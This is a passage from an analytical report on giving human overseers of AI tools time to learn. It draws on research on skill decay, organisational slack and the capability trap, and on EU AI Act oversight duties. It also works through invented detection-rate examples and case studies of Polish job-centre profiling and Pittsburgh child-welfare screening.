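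In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of the later examinations analysed without AI, which is far more unaided practice than most employers would schedule. If AI did cause the fall in detection, ordinary work on AI-free days was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors also divided their work between rooms with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. Neither study included a group that used AI all the time, so neither can show how much the unaided work helped.

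Feedback may matter as much as hours of practice. Bainbridge thought that people build working knowledge by finding out whether their decisions were right, and a doctor who misses an adenoma on an AI-free day usually doesn't find out. Practising on old cases with known answers gives staff this feedback without withholding a useful tool from a patient or claimant.

Organisations would also have to make sure that staff practised without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers solved the problem only by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens.

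Practice without AI does not always need learning time as defined here. A referee who writes one real ruling a week unaided still produces a ruling, so the organisation loses only the extra time it takes. If each ruling takes two hours longer, that adds up to about 100 hours a year. But all the time spent practising on an old case counts as learning time.

Forming a skill probably takes much more practice than maintaining one. Pedersen and colleagues cite thresholds of 325 colonoscopies on male patients and 539 on female patients for reaching an adequate adenoma detection rate. No comparable figure exists for benefit appeals, but if a new referee needed to write 100 rulings unaided at four hours each, the practice would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks. By comparison, the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had received 20 hours of AI literacy training.

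## Organisational slack and when learning time pays for itself

According to Premise 3, other work will take up the hours staff need for practice unless the organisation reserves them. Even if that is true, a manager still has to decide whether reserving them is worthwhile, because overseers can't check new cases while they practise on old ones. Research on organisational slack is relevant to both points, although most of it concerns innovation and profit.

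### What spare resources are for

Even very successful firms keep some slack, although conventional economic theory predicts that a firm in equilibrium has none. *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning* (Suzuki, 2013) starts from Richard Cyert and James March's 1963 description of organisations as coalitions whose members have competing aims. Cyert and March defined slack as the difference between the resources an organisation has and the payments it must make to hold its coalition together. A firm builds up slack in good years and draws on it in bad ones. Slack also funds projects that managers would reject under a tight budget.

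In 1981, L. J. Bourgeois called slack a "cushion of actual or potential resources" that lets an organisation adapt to pressure and initiate change. Lawson's *In praise of slack* (2001) concentrates on time and staff that managers do not constantly judge by short-term efficiency. Lawson argued that complex systems need more time for monitoring. By that reasoning, an appeals office that adopts a drafting tool should plan for more spare hours than before, although managers often buy such tools so they can plan for fewer.

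Other economists regard slack as waste. In agency theory, which studies conflicts between owners and the managers they employ, managers spend spare resources on pleasant offices or unrelated acquisitions. Ordinary budgets and audits may not stop them, because slack by definition has no fixed purpose to check spending against. A head of appeals might similarly worry that referees will waste a free afternoon without anyone being able to tell.

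Suzuki suggests that slack has opposite effects on two kinds of search. When a department misses a target, its staff look for a solution close to the problem, and slack makes them less likely to search because they can absorb the shortfall. But slack encourages exploration unrelated to current performance. If this applies to AI, overseers with free hours might look for new uses for a tool instead of investigating the mistakes it already makes. An organisation that wants better oversight may therefore need to say what the hours are for, even if it leaves the details to staff.

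### Departments, firms and college breaks

In the best-known study of how much slack is enough, *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) examined 264 departments of two multinational corporations and found that both too little and too much slack were associated with less innovation. In *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?*, Nohria and Gulati (1997) explain that departments with too little slack avoid any experiment that might fail, while those with too much become complacent and stop weeding out poor projects. They advise managers to look for the right amount instead of asking whether slack is good or bad.

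Other researchers have found different patterns. *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (2004) combined 66 studies and found that firms with more slack had better financial results, for all three types of slack measured. *Organizational slack*, a study of 529 Taiwanese high-tech companies from 1997 to 2005, found a U-shaped relationship, in which companies with a moderate amount of slack performed worst. The findings may differ partly because some studies measured innovation and others measured financial performance. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a profitable firm can afford more slack.

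In *Slack Time and Innovation*, Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues (2018) studied time instead of money and used a better method to isolate its effect. Using data on 165,410 projects from Kickstarter, a website where people ask the public to fund new products and creative work, they compared weeks when top local universities were on break with weeks when they were in session, allowing for differences between cities and times of year. The number of new projects rose by up to 45% during breaks.

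Free time seems to have caused the increase. When engineering schools were on break, people launched more technology projects but not more art projects, and the reverse happened when art and design schools were on break. More projects also appeared on days when snow closed the universities, which students could not have planned for.

Agrawal and colleagues explain the results with a simple model in which a project's value equals the quality of the idea multiplied by the effort its creator puts in:

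value = quality × effort

Effort is easier to spare when people have free time, so they can work harder on their good ideas, but they also pursue weak ideas that they would have dropped in a busy week. During breaks, people launched more projects of very high and very low value and fewer in between, as the model predicts. These projects also had larger teams with more varied skills, probably because people were free at the same time. After Kickstarter changed its rules to screen out weak projects in two categories, the share of high-value and team projects among those launched in these categories during breaks rose.

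These outcomes measure innovation rather than oversight. An overseer who wastes an afternoon on a weak idea also completes fewer checks. Still, the finding about shared time could apply to oversight. Subject experts and AI specialists often need to learn from each other, so having the same two hours free may help them more than having two hours free at different times.

Studies of health care come somewhat closer to measuring oversight. *Association of Work Environment With Missed and Rushed Care Tasks* asked care aides in nursing homes whether they had left any tasks undone. Each one-unit increase in a care unit's score for slack time was associated with about twice the odds that an aide had missed no tasks (odds ratio 2.03, 95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.86). Rushed care was less common in units with more slack in staffing, but it was not linked to slack time. Well-run homes may simply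 have both more slack and better care. Skipping a task also differs from missing an AI error, because the aide usually knows it has happened and the overseer does not.

Slack can also harm safety. *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units* notes that extra people, equipment or procedures can make workers complacent because they trust the added safeguard too much. An appeals office that used spare staff to add a second reviewer could have this problem if each reviewer assumed the other would catch errors.

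### Slack that exists only on paper

An organisation can promise learning time without providing any. Bertels (2024), in *Rhetorical or Genuine Slack Time?*, studied research and development organisations that let staff spend some of their time on projects they chose themselves. Google's "20% time" is a well-known example. In many organisations, staff had so much other work that the slack was "merely rhetorical". They put urgent requests ahead of their own projects because delaying the requests seemed too harmful.

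In a talk about the study, Bertels quoted a scientist who compared colleagues to people carrying trays so full that the food was sliding off. Bertels also described how managers can mistake recovery for slack. If a referee works ten hours of overtime one week and has ten quiet hours the next, the referee appears to have time to learn in the second week but has had no spare hours over the two weeks.

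Bertels recommends planning jobs so that assigned work fills less than 100% of a person's time, and paying for the rest out of a budget. Staff also need protection from urgent work during the unassigned hours. For example, an on-call system lets one person handle emergencies while the others carry on undisturbed.

*Explaining organisational responses to a board-level quality improvement intervention*, a study of six organisations in the English National Health Service, shows how outside pressure can take up the time needed for improvement. Participants said that improving quality required "thinking space" and "someone to do the doing". Organisations that failed national standards, such as the four-hour limit on waits in emergency departments, tended to have the least time for this. They concentrated on meeting the standards, and had to write more reports for regulators and attend more meetings.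 One organisation with more freedom negotiated funding for additional improvement staff.

This evidence supports premise 3, with one qualification. Bertels found that slack time comes in waves, as core work slows down and staff have new ideas. An organisation with dependable quiet periods might therefore get some learning done without reserving fixed hours. *How to Choose and Implement Slack Time Models* (Bertels, 2022) distinguishes continuous blocks of time from structured and unstructured intermittent time. For overseers, these might mean a fortnight away from casework, every Friday afternoon, or whatever quiet hours turn up. Unstructured time would do little for an appeals office with a permanent backlog.

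### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain why organisations often stop making time for improvement even when managers believe in it. They conducted more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and telecommunications, and built simulation models of what they saw. In their account, output depends on how long people work and how capable their process is. An extra hour of work adds one hour's output, while an hour spent on training, maintenance or finding the cause of defects can, after a delay, raise the output of every later hour.

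The capability trap, as Repenning and Sterman call it, begins when output falls short of a target and managers press staff to produce more. Staff first cut breaks and work overtime, then skip training and maintenance. Capability does not fall immediately, so output rises and the pressure seems to have worked. Over the following months, machines wear out, procedures become outdated and defects accumulate. Output falls below the target again, managers apply more pressure, and staff have even less time for improvement.

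In their simulations, output rises and then falls below its original level when people work harder at the expense of improvement. When people spend more time on improvement, output falls first and then rises to a permanently higher level. A manager who judges the two policies after a month could therefore choose the wrong one.

Managers may also learn the wrong lesson. In an example by Repenning and Sterman, a department needs six more hours of productive work per person each week. Under pressure, staff find two of those hours by cutting breaks and other unproductive time, and take the other four from training, experiments and improvement. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth and concludes that people had been slacking. Only two of those hours came from extra effort, so the manager overestimates the effect of pressure on effort by a factor of three. When output later falls, the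 manager is likely to blame laziness again.

The case studies include direct evidence that work pressure displaces learning. One company spent millions on a new process for developing products. Managers blamed its failure on undisciplined engineers, but one engineer said, "We never had time to take the courses". Others said they learned the new tools while using them to meet existing deadlines.

Repenning and Sterman also describe companies that escaped. One was the chemicals company Du Pont, which spent 10–30% more on maintenance than industry leaders, relative to the value of its plants, but whose equipment was available 10–15% less of the time. Mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. Du Pont staff turned a simulation of the problem into a workshop game that took players through several years of maintenance decisions in a few hours. Plants that adopted the programme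 cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. Company-wide job cuts later limited the programme's expansion.

At a BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme. The refinery carried on because managers had seen the same temporary rise in the game. The average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 to 58 months. A team there also stopped the refinery from burning off surplus butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The work took two weeks and cost $5,000, and team members had known how to do it for eight years.

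The Du Pont comparison was not randomised, so the plants that joined may have had better managers or more to gain. The butane example also complicates the case for learning time, because the team already had the knowledge but believed it had no time or resources to act on it. Overseers may benefit more from using some reserved hours to report and fix known faults in a tool than to learn about new ones.

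Failure can also be harder to notice in oversight than in manufacturing. When a factory neglects maintenance, its output eventually falls and managers can see that something is wrong. A referee who has lost skill can sign as many rulings as before, so output figures may not show the problem. Nobody appears to have tested whether the capability trap occurs in AI oversight, but if it does, it could last longer than in a factory because managers would have less reason to suspect it.

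### A manager who sees the loss coming

In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) use a mathematical model to show that even a manager who fully expects AI to reduce a worker's skill may still choose to use AI heavily. In the model, people gain skill by working without AI and lose it by relying on AI, and someone who uses AI for half of their work eventually falls to half of their potential skill.

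The simplest version of the model covers a tool that adds the same amount to everyone's productivity, whatever their skill:

output = S + αu − γu²

Here S is the worker's skill, u is the share of work done with AI, and α measures how much the AI contributes. Each further use of AI is less valuable because people hand over the easiest tasks first, and γ measures this decline.

For one of their charts, Caosun and Aral set potential skill and γ to 1, the rate of learning and forgetting to 0.3, and the discount rate to 0.1. The discount rate measures how much less the manager values later output than immediate output. If α is 1, the manager's best choice is to use AI for 12.5% of the work. Output immediately rises from 1 to about 1.11. Skill then declines to 0.875, and output settles at about 0.98, slightly below where it started. A more impatient manager, with a discount rate of 0.3, would use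 AI for 25% of the work, and output would rise to about 1.19 at first but end at about 0.94.

In both cases, the manager values the early gain more than the later loss. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only when this choice leaves the worker worse off than without AI, either because the manager is more short-sighted than the worker or because skill has value that the manager ignores. Oversight could have a similar problem, because claimants bear much of the cost when a referee's skill fades, and the office's budget may not reflect that cost.

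In the model, AI can still raise output permanently, as it does with the first set of values when α is above 1.25. The rates of learning and forgetting are also assumptions, and the model measures output but not how many errors people catch.

Lost skill may also make the decision hard to reverse. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which people tend to copy more successful colleagues. If everyone is an expert, AI spreads only when AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work. But with the model's default values, once everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill, they return to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls to about 32% of the value of expert work. Anyone who tries to go back performs poorly at first and may give up before recovering their skill. If people relearn twice as fast,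 the threshold rises to about 49%, which makes returning easier.

Lambiotte's model covers whole populations and not training programmes, but it suggests that cancelling learning time during a busy year and planning to restore it later is risky, because restarting could take more hours than continuing would have.

*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) summarises work by Bondi and Johnson, who found that standard productivity measures may overstate AI's long-term benefits because they do not fully account for changes in skill. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, gives a hypothetical example in which a person's score falls from 90 to 85 with AI and from 80 to 70 without it. The apparent benefit of AI grows from 10 points to 15, even though the person performs worse both with and without it.

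### How much better overseers must become

The trade-off between learning time and checking is easiest to see in a team with no slack. The numbers in this example are invented. The team has 400 working hours a week and receives 1,200 AI outputs, each of which takes 20 minutes to check, so checking them all takes every available hour. If 5% of the outputs are faulty and the team detects 80% of the faults, it catches 48 out of 60.

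Now the manager reserves 10% of the hours for learning. The remaining 360 hours are enough to check 1,080 outputs, which contain 54 errors on average. The team needs a detection rate of 48/54, or 88.9%, to catch 48 of those errors. If learning doesn't raise the rate to at least that level, the team catches fewer errors than before.

The general rule is:

required detection rate = d/(1 − s)

Here d is the old detection rate and s is the share of checking hours the manager reserves. The share of faulty outputs does not affect the answer as long as the unchecked outputs are no better or worse than the rest.

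| Detection rate before | Rate needed with 5% reserved | Rate needed with 10% reserved | Rate needed with 20% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42.1% | 44.4% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 80% | 84.2% | 88.9% | 100% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 100% | Impossible |

A team that catches few errors can make up for the time spent learning with a small improvement. With 10% of its hours reserved for learning, a team that catches 40% of errors needs to gain only 4.4 percentage points, while a team that catches 90% would have to catch every error. A lasting gain as large as the one that followed brief feedback in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment would easily justify reserving 10% of the hours.

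The calculation assumes that nobody checks the other 120 outputs. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review each one properly and C is the reviewers' available time. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers either skip some outputs or review each one less thoroughly.

The team could choose the second option and spend 18 minutes on each output instead of 20. This would do little harm if the last two minutes of a check rarely revealed anything. But *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. The effect in another office would depend on how much spare time its checks already included.

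A better option is to skip the outputs that are least likely to be wrong. Suppose the team can identify 120 outputs of which only 2% are faulty. Those contain 2.4 errors, leaving 57.6 in the outputs the team still checks. To catch 48 errors, it then needs a detection rate of 83.3% instead of 88.9%. Choosing those 120 outputs takes some knowledge of where the AI fails, which staff could learn in the reserved hours.

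The team could also hold the 120 outputs until someone has time to check them. At the original detection rate of 80%, 10.8 errors would go undetected among the 1,080 outputs released, the same 1% as before. Reserving time would not make the released work less safe, but the backlog would grow by 120 outputs a week, or 6,240 a year, which in a benefits office would mean more people waiting for decisions.

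### When skills would otherwise fade

Learning time can also be worth the hours it takes if it prevents a decline in detection. Suppose that practice keeps the same invented team's detection rate at 80%, and that without practice the rate falls by two percentage points a month. If the team reserves 10% of its hours for practice, it catches 80% of 54 errors, or 43.2 a week. If it reserves none, it starts by catching 48 a week, and that weekly figure falls by 1.2 each month.

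| Months since the start | Weekly catches with time reserved | Weekly catches without | Total lead of the reserving team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2 | 48.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 43.2 | 43.2 | −42 |
| 8 | 43.2 | 38.4 | 0 |
| 12 | 43.2 | 33.6 | 125 |

The team that reserves time for learning draws level in weekly catches after four months, by which time it has caught 42 fewer errors in total. It makes up that deficit over the next four months and is ahead after that. A manager who reviewed the policy after three months would see only that the team had caught fewer errors.

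If the rate falls by r each month, the team draws level after sd/r months and is ahead in total after twice that time. In the example, these periods are four months (0.1 × 0.8/0.02) and eight months. If the rate fell by only half a percentage point a month, they would be 16 and 32 months. By then, the vendor might have replaced the tool or some staff might have left. Repenning and Sterman similarly note that improvements don't last as long in organisations where products and people change quickly.

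In the long run, the level at which the detection rate stops falling matters more than how fast it falls. A team that reserves 10% of its hours for learning catches as much each week as a team that checks everything with a detection rate of 72%. If the rate without practice would never fall below 75%, preventing decay would never make up for the checking lost to reserved time. If the rate would fall at the same speed but level off at 70%, the team that reserves time would need about twelve and a half months to overtake the other in total catches. An organisation therefore needs to know how much skill its overseers retain from ordinary work.

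The existing evidence cannot provide that number. Studies of colonoscopy have produced conflicting results on whether experienced doctors lose any skill when they use AI. Other tools have sometimes helped people learn. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Checking AI output may also be useful practice. In a simulated workflow by Heydari, it develops the reviewer's expertise as well as the AI's capabilities.

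If the detection rate doesn't decay without learning time or improve with it, reserving that time would only make the hypothetical team catch fewer errors, by 4.8 a week or about 250 a year. Managers could find out which case applies to them by planting errors for several months before they reserve any time and measuring whether the detection rate falls.

### Using an extra person

The calculation changes when the learning hours come from slack. Suppose the same team hires one more person for 40 hours a week. It can now reserve 40 hours for learning and still check all 1,200 outputs. The organisation pays an extra salary, but any rise in the detection rate means the team catches more errors.

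The organisation could instead use those 40 hours for other work, such as a second review of 120 randomly chosen outputs. These would contain six errors, of which the first reviewer would already have caught 4.8. If the second reviewer caught 80% of the remaining 1.2, the team would gain about one catch a week. Learning would produce the same gain if it raised the detection rate across all 1,200 outputs from 80% to 81.6%. The second reviewer might catch fewer, because errors that one person misses are often hard for a similarly trained colleague to see.

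## Oversight and staff time in public bodies

A public body usually can't hire an extra overseer when it needs one, because a legislature or ministry sets its budget in advance. Its overseers might still get time to learn if the law required their employer to provide it. The EU's AI Act, which applies to public authorities as well as companies, is the obvious place to look for such a duty.

### What the EU AI Act requires

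The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. A benefits office that buys a drafting tool is a deployer. Most of the rules on oversight concern "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. A tool like Nevada's would probably count as high-risk if a European office used one, although providers can exempt some systems if they judge that the systems pose no significant risk.

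Three articles deal with what overseers know.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support the development of staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design systems that people can oversee effectively | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
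| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent, trained and supported overseers | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened the wording of Article 4. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to the regulation's preamble, a stricter duty would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller ones. The law does not prescribe a course either, and there are no standardised training measures, according to *AI literacy*, a guidance page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

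*Article 14*, part of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, states that overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to ensure that overseers have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Under the Act's preamble, quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, this competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy. An office might therefore satisfy Article 4 by offering staff an online course, yet breach Article 26 if the referee who signs the rulings still doesn't understand the tool.

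The omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2026, Article 4 is the only one of the three that organisations have to follow. Most high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption is temporary, and providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

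None of the three articles mentions working time, caseloads or hours of training. The closest the Act comes to a staffing rule is in Article 14, which requires at least two people to separately confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. That rule does not specify how much time they get, and it has exceptions for police and border work. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

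A court could still decide that "necessary support" includes enough time. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, the European Commission promised later guidelines on deployers' obligations, which might address the question. These would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, also allows national laws and collective agreements that better protect workers' rights where employers use AI. A union of benefits staff could try to negotiate a fixed number of learning hours on that basis.

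### Why awareness is hard to enforce

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how anyone could enforce it, given that awareness is a state of mind. They reject the reading, which providers may adopt, that a warning in the manual is enough. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they argue that a measure to raise awareness has to work, and that evidence of automation bias could count as evidence that the measure has failed.

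Such evidence is hard to get because a lawsuit typically concerns one decision or a few, and psychologists need many to establish a bias. If a referee signs one faulty draft, the cause might be automation bias, a misreading of the law or a bad day. Investigators could rerun the work as an experiment with planted errors, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too slow and expensive for most cases. They think courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what staff were told about the bias and check decision time stamps for signs of inattention.

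Time stamps would reveal a shortage of checking time better than a shortage of learning time. If a referee approved 40 drafts in 20 minutes, the log would show it. But a referee who spent 15 minutes on each draft would appear careful in the log, even if they no longer knew the law well enough to spot the errors.

A court also needs to know what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which suggests the selection is unfair by the provider's measure. The employer might still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on that measure. Errors in legal rulings are harder still to establish, because that takes another legal procedure.

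This problem is less serious for an office that tests its own staff, because it can plant errors that no lawyer would dispute, such as a repealed section of law or a witness who never testified. This test would leave out disputed cases, where a referee's judgement may matter most.

Laux and Ruschemeier's other main criticism is that the Act places the explicit duty to raise awareness of automation bias on providers, when it should fall on deployers instead or as well. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but deployers control workload, training, accountability and the working environment, all of which can affect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Articles 14 and 26 together plausibly oblige deployers to raise awareness of the bias too, to the extent that they control its causes. They are less sure that the current wording covers measures such as a lower caseload, which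 can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

Earlier in the legislative process, the European Parliament issued an opinion, quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, warning that people who work with AI "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". This warning, which is not in the final Act, is close to premise 2, that AI use removes the practice people need.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. Ideally, organisations would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, though a checklist of known causes and remedies would be cheaper. They preferred standards because they thought legislators were unlikely to amend the Act soon. Legislators did amend it a year later, but did not change the wording on automation bias. The standards can still be influenced. European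 Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management for providers.

### Can oversight rules do harm?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. It concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, because they struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and to decide when to override it.

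Green argues that human oversight policies then do harm by making faulty or controversial systems look acceptable. An agency that might have rejected an unreliable tool adopts it because a person will check the results. When the tool injures someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who signed off on its output. Green calls for institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

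Learning time could be part of the problem Green describes, because an agency might cite its training budget to defend a tool that no amount of training would make safe. But his remedy would also fairly test whether learning time helps. An agency required to show that its oversight works would need to measure how many errors its staff catch with their current caseloads and training. If they caught too few, it would have to improve those conditions or give up the tool.

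Johann Laux's reply, *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), accepts that overseers are often unreliable. It argues that democracies have long dealt with unreliable officials by designing institutions to compensate for their weaknesses, for example by limiting terms of office, having groups decide together and requiring officials to justify their decisions. An appeals office might similarly rotate referees between drafting and checking, or have two of them decide the most serious cases.

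Both positions expect little from a person who is simply told to be careful, but they disagree about how much the right institution can improve that person's performance. The control-room experiments by Manzey and colleagues support some optimism, because far fewer students followed a wrong diagnosis if they had already seen the aid fail. However, those students had no backlog and no supervisor to displease. Two cases from public services show how staff behaved under both pressures.

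### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. According to Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*, the job centres had been trying to become more efficient after the global financial crisis, partly by giving people more individual advice.

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a 2018 article by Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska, describes a simple calculation based on 24 questions with fixed answers, each worth a set number of points. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, such as a person's age, education and time out of work. A counsellor interviewed the person and entered the other 16. The total score decided the profile. A counsellor could change the result, but the software recorded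 the change and the counsellor was expected to type in a justification.

Counsellors changed fewer than one result in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that published a report on the system in 2015. Researchers have put this down to counsellors having too little time to think about individual cases, fearing how supervisors would react, and believing that the computer was objective.

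*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to examine why counsellors so seldom overrode an algorithm. Staff were reluctant to do so even though they were critical of it. Their reluctance depended on policy and on the organisation, including electronic surveillance, management and working conditions. A course on the weaknesses of algorithms would have confirmed what these counsellors already suspected, but it would not have made it safer for them to act on their suspicions.

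Some counsellors also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. For example, a counsellor might believe that a carpenter with a bad back needs retraining, but expect the software to give him a profile that excludes it. She could choose a slightly different answer to one of the 16 questions to get the profile she wants, and the statistics would record that she had accepted the computer's result. If counsellors openly change six of 1,000 profiles and influence 40 others this way, the official rate of disagreement is 0.6% but the true rate is 4.6%.

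The official rate therefore understates how much judgement the counsellors used. It also doesn't measure the share of wrong profiles they caught, because nobody knows how many profiles were wrong. Managers who never see the hidden corrections cannot learn where the system fails or pass the lesson on to new staff.

A public body whose staff almost never change the computer's result, such as a job centre, could face legal consequences today. Under Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, people have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice considered whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated score, even though a person had formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight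 rules and still be making automated decisions under this test.

### Child-welfare screening in Pennsylvania

Staff who answer the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, behaved differently. They decide which reports the county should investigate. Since 2016, a tool has used county records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for each report. The score estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home later.

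For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of the information behind the scores, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had seen and decided. Staff changed their behaviour after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. This held even for the highest scores, where the county required an investigation unless a supervisor approved an exception.

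The study is unusual because it covers real decisions and the tool's errors could be identified afterwards. It does not show that staff recognised the fault, since they may have formed their own view of each report and found that the score differed from it. The recalculated score is also only a better estimate of risk and does not prove whether an investigation was needed.

The effort required to disagree does not explain the difference between the two cases. A Polish counsellor had to type a justification, while a hotline worker facing a top score had to persuade a supervisor, which sounds at least as demanding. Lack of contact with the person concerned does not explain it either, since the Polish counsellors conducted the interviews themselves.

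The hotline workers heard the caller's allegation, while the tool's score used only past records. They could also look at many of those records themselves, which gave them some chance of noticing when a score didn't fit a family's history. In Poland, the counsellor's answers went into the score, so the result may have looked like a summary of the interview rather than a second opinion to compare with it.

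Practice probably helped too. Hotline workers had made the same decision without a score before the tool arrived, and they continued to decide on each report. Like Bainbridge's former manual operators, they had learned their skills before automation. The study can't show whether workers who had only ever worked with the tool would do as well ten years later. Polish counsellors also knew their clients and the local job market, but sorting people into the three profiles was a new task that came with the software.

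The largest difference may have been what staff thought their employer wanted. The county presented the score to staff as help with a decision that was still theirs to make. Polish counsellors worked under a policy that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe as ambiguous, and their software recorded every open disagreement. The counsellors seem to have been weaker on power and motivation than on knowledge, which are among the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer.

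Neither case involved a measured amount of learning time, so neither directly tests whether oversight requires it. The Polish case suggests that learning time alone may not be enough. If an agency gives staff time to study but questions every override, they are likely to be well informed but reluctant to challenge the system.

### Training and workload since 2025

More recent evaluations cover workload in more detail, though mainly as an obstacle to adopting AI. In 2023, NHS England began a programme to introduce AI tools for chest scans at 66 hospital trusts. Angus Ramsay of University College London and colleagues published an evaluation of it in 2025. Contracting took four to ten months longer than planned, and by June 2025 a third of the trusts were not yet using the tools in clinical practice. One of the main difficulties was involving clinical staff who already had heavy workloads.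 The researchers recommended training staff to use AI safely and effectively, and providing dedicated project managers.

This fits premise 3, because staff with full caseloads had little time for a new task, even with a national programme's support. The evaluation did not count how many AI errors the radiologists caught. A trust that delayed its launch because staff were too busy may also have been safer than one that launched on time with equally busy staff.

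Public bodies often can't fill gaps in staff knowledge by hiring specialists. In a 2025 report on AI in government, the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee noted that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. If a ministry can't hire people who understand AI systems, its existing overseers have to learn more about them, which takes working time.

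Public employers sometimes reserve time for staff learning. Under the 2003 contract for NHS consultants in England, a full-time week normally consists of ten four-hour blocks. Of these, 7.5 are for patient care and 2.5, or ten hours, are for supporting activities such as training, continuing education, teaching, research and clinical audit. Only part of this is learning time as defined here, and a consultant may spend most of it on teaching and administration. The contract still shows that a publicly funded employer can write protected hours into a job despite long waiting lists.

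The arrangement covers senior doctors, who have a strong professional body and must show that they are keeping up to date to keep practising. Benefits officers and hotline workers usually have neither such a body nor such a requirement. If bargaining power decides who gets protected time, staff who oversee AI in welfare offices may get much less than those in hospitals, whatever the risks. No published audit appears to compare the two groups, or to test whether public bodies that protect learning time catch more AI errors than those that don't.

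### Budgets, legal duties and promised savings

Companies and public bodies both have tight budgets and busy staff, but public bodies often commit to savings before they know whether an AI tool will deliver them, and they cannot turn work away if it doesn't.

Early estimates of time saved tend to be optimistic. In June 2025, the UK government announced that civil servants in a trial of Microsoft's AI assistant had saved an average of 26 minutes a day, by their own estimates. In a separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade, published later that year, users reported saving time on some tasks, but the evaluation found no robust evidence that this made the department more productive.

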